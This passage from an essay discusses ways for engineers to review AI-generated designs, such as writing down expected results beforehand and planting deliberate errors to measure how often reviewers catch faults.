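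AI reviews may also steer people towards minor faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems, but did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's design takes the engineer more effort. An engineer could spend ten minutes writing down roughly what a bracket should weigh, where the stress should peak and how high that peak should be. Designing a whole bracket for comparison would defeat the purpose of using AI. If the AI's plot shows the peak somewhere else, either the engineer or the AI has misunderstood the loads. Having a specific disagreement to investigate is more useful to the engineer than a general duty to be careful. As with other kinds of cognitive forcing, the risk is that people cling to their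 first answer and reject a better design.

Planted errors add no work for the reviewer, but somebody else has to make them, keep a list, and withdraw every altered part before it reaches the workshop. They are mainly useful for measuring how well reviewers catch errors, as in Anthropic's test, though the measurement is rough unless there are many of them. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could easily have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Knowing that some designs contain planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but Anthropic didn't test that. A company that tries it should also count how many sound designs its reviewers reject, because reviewers who expect planted errors may start to see errors that aren't there.
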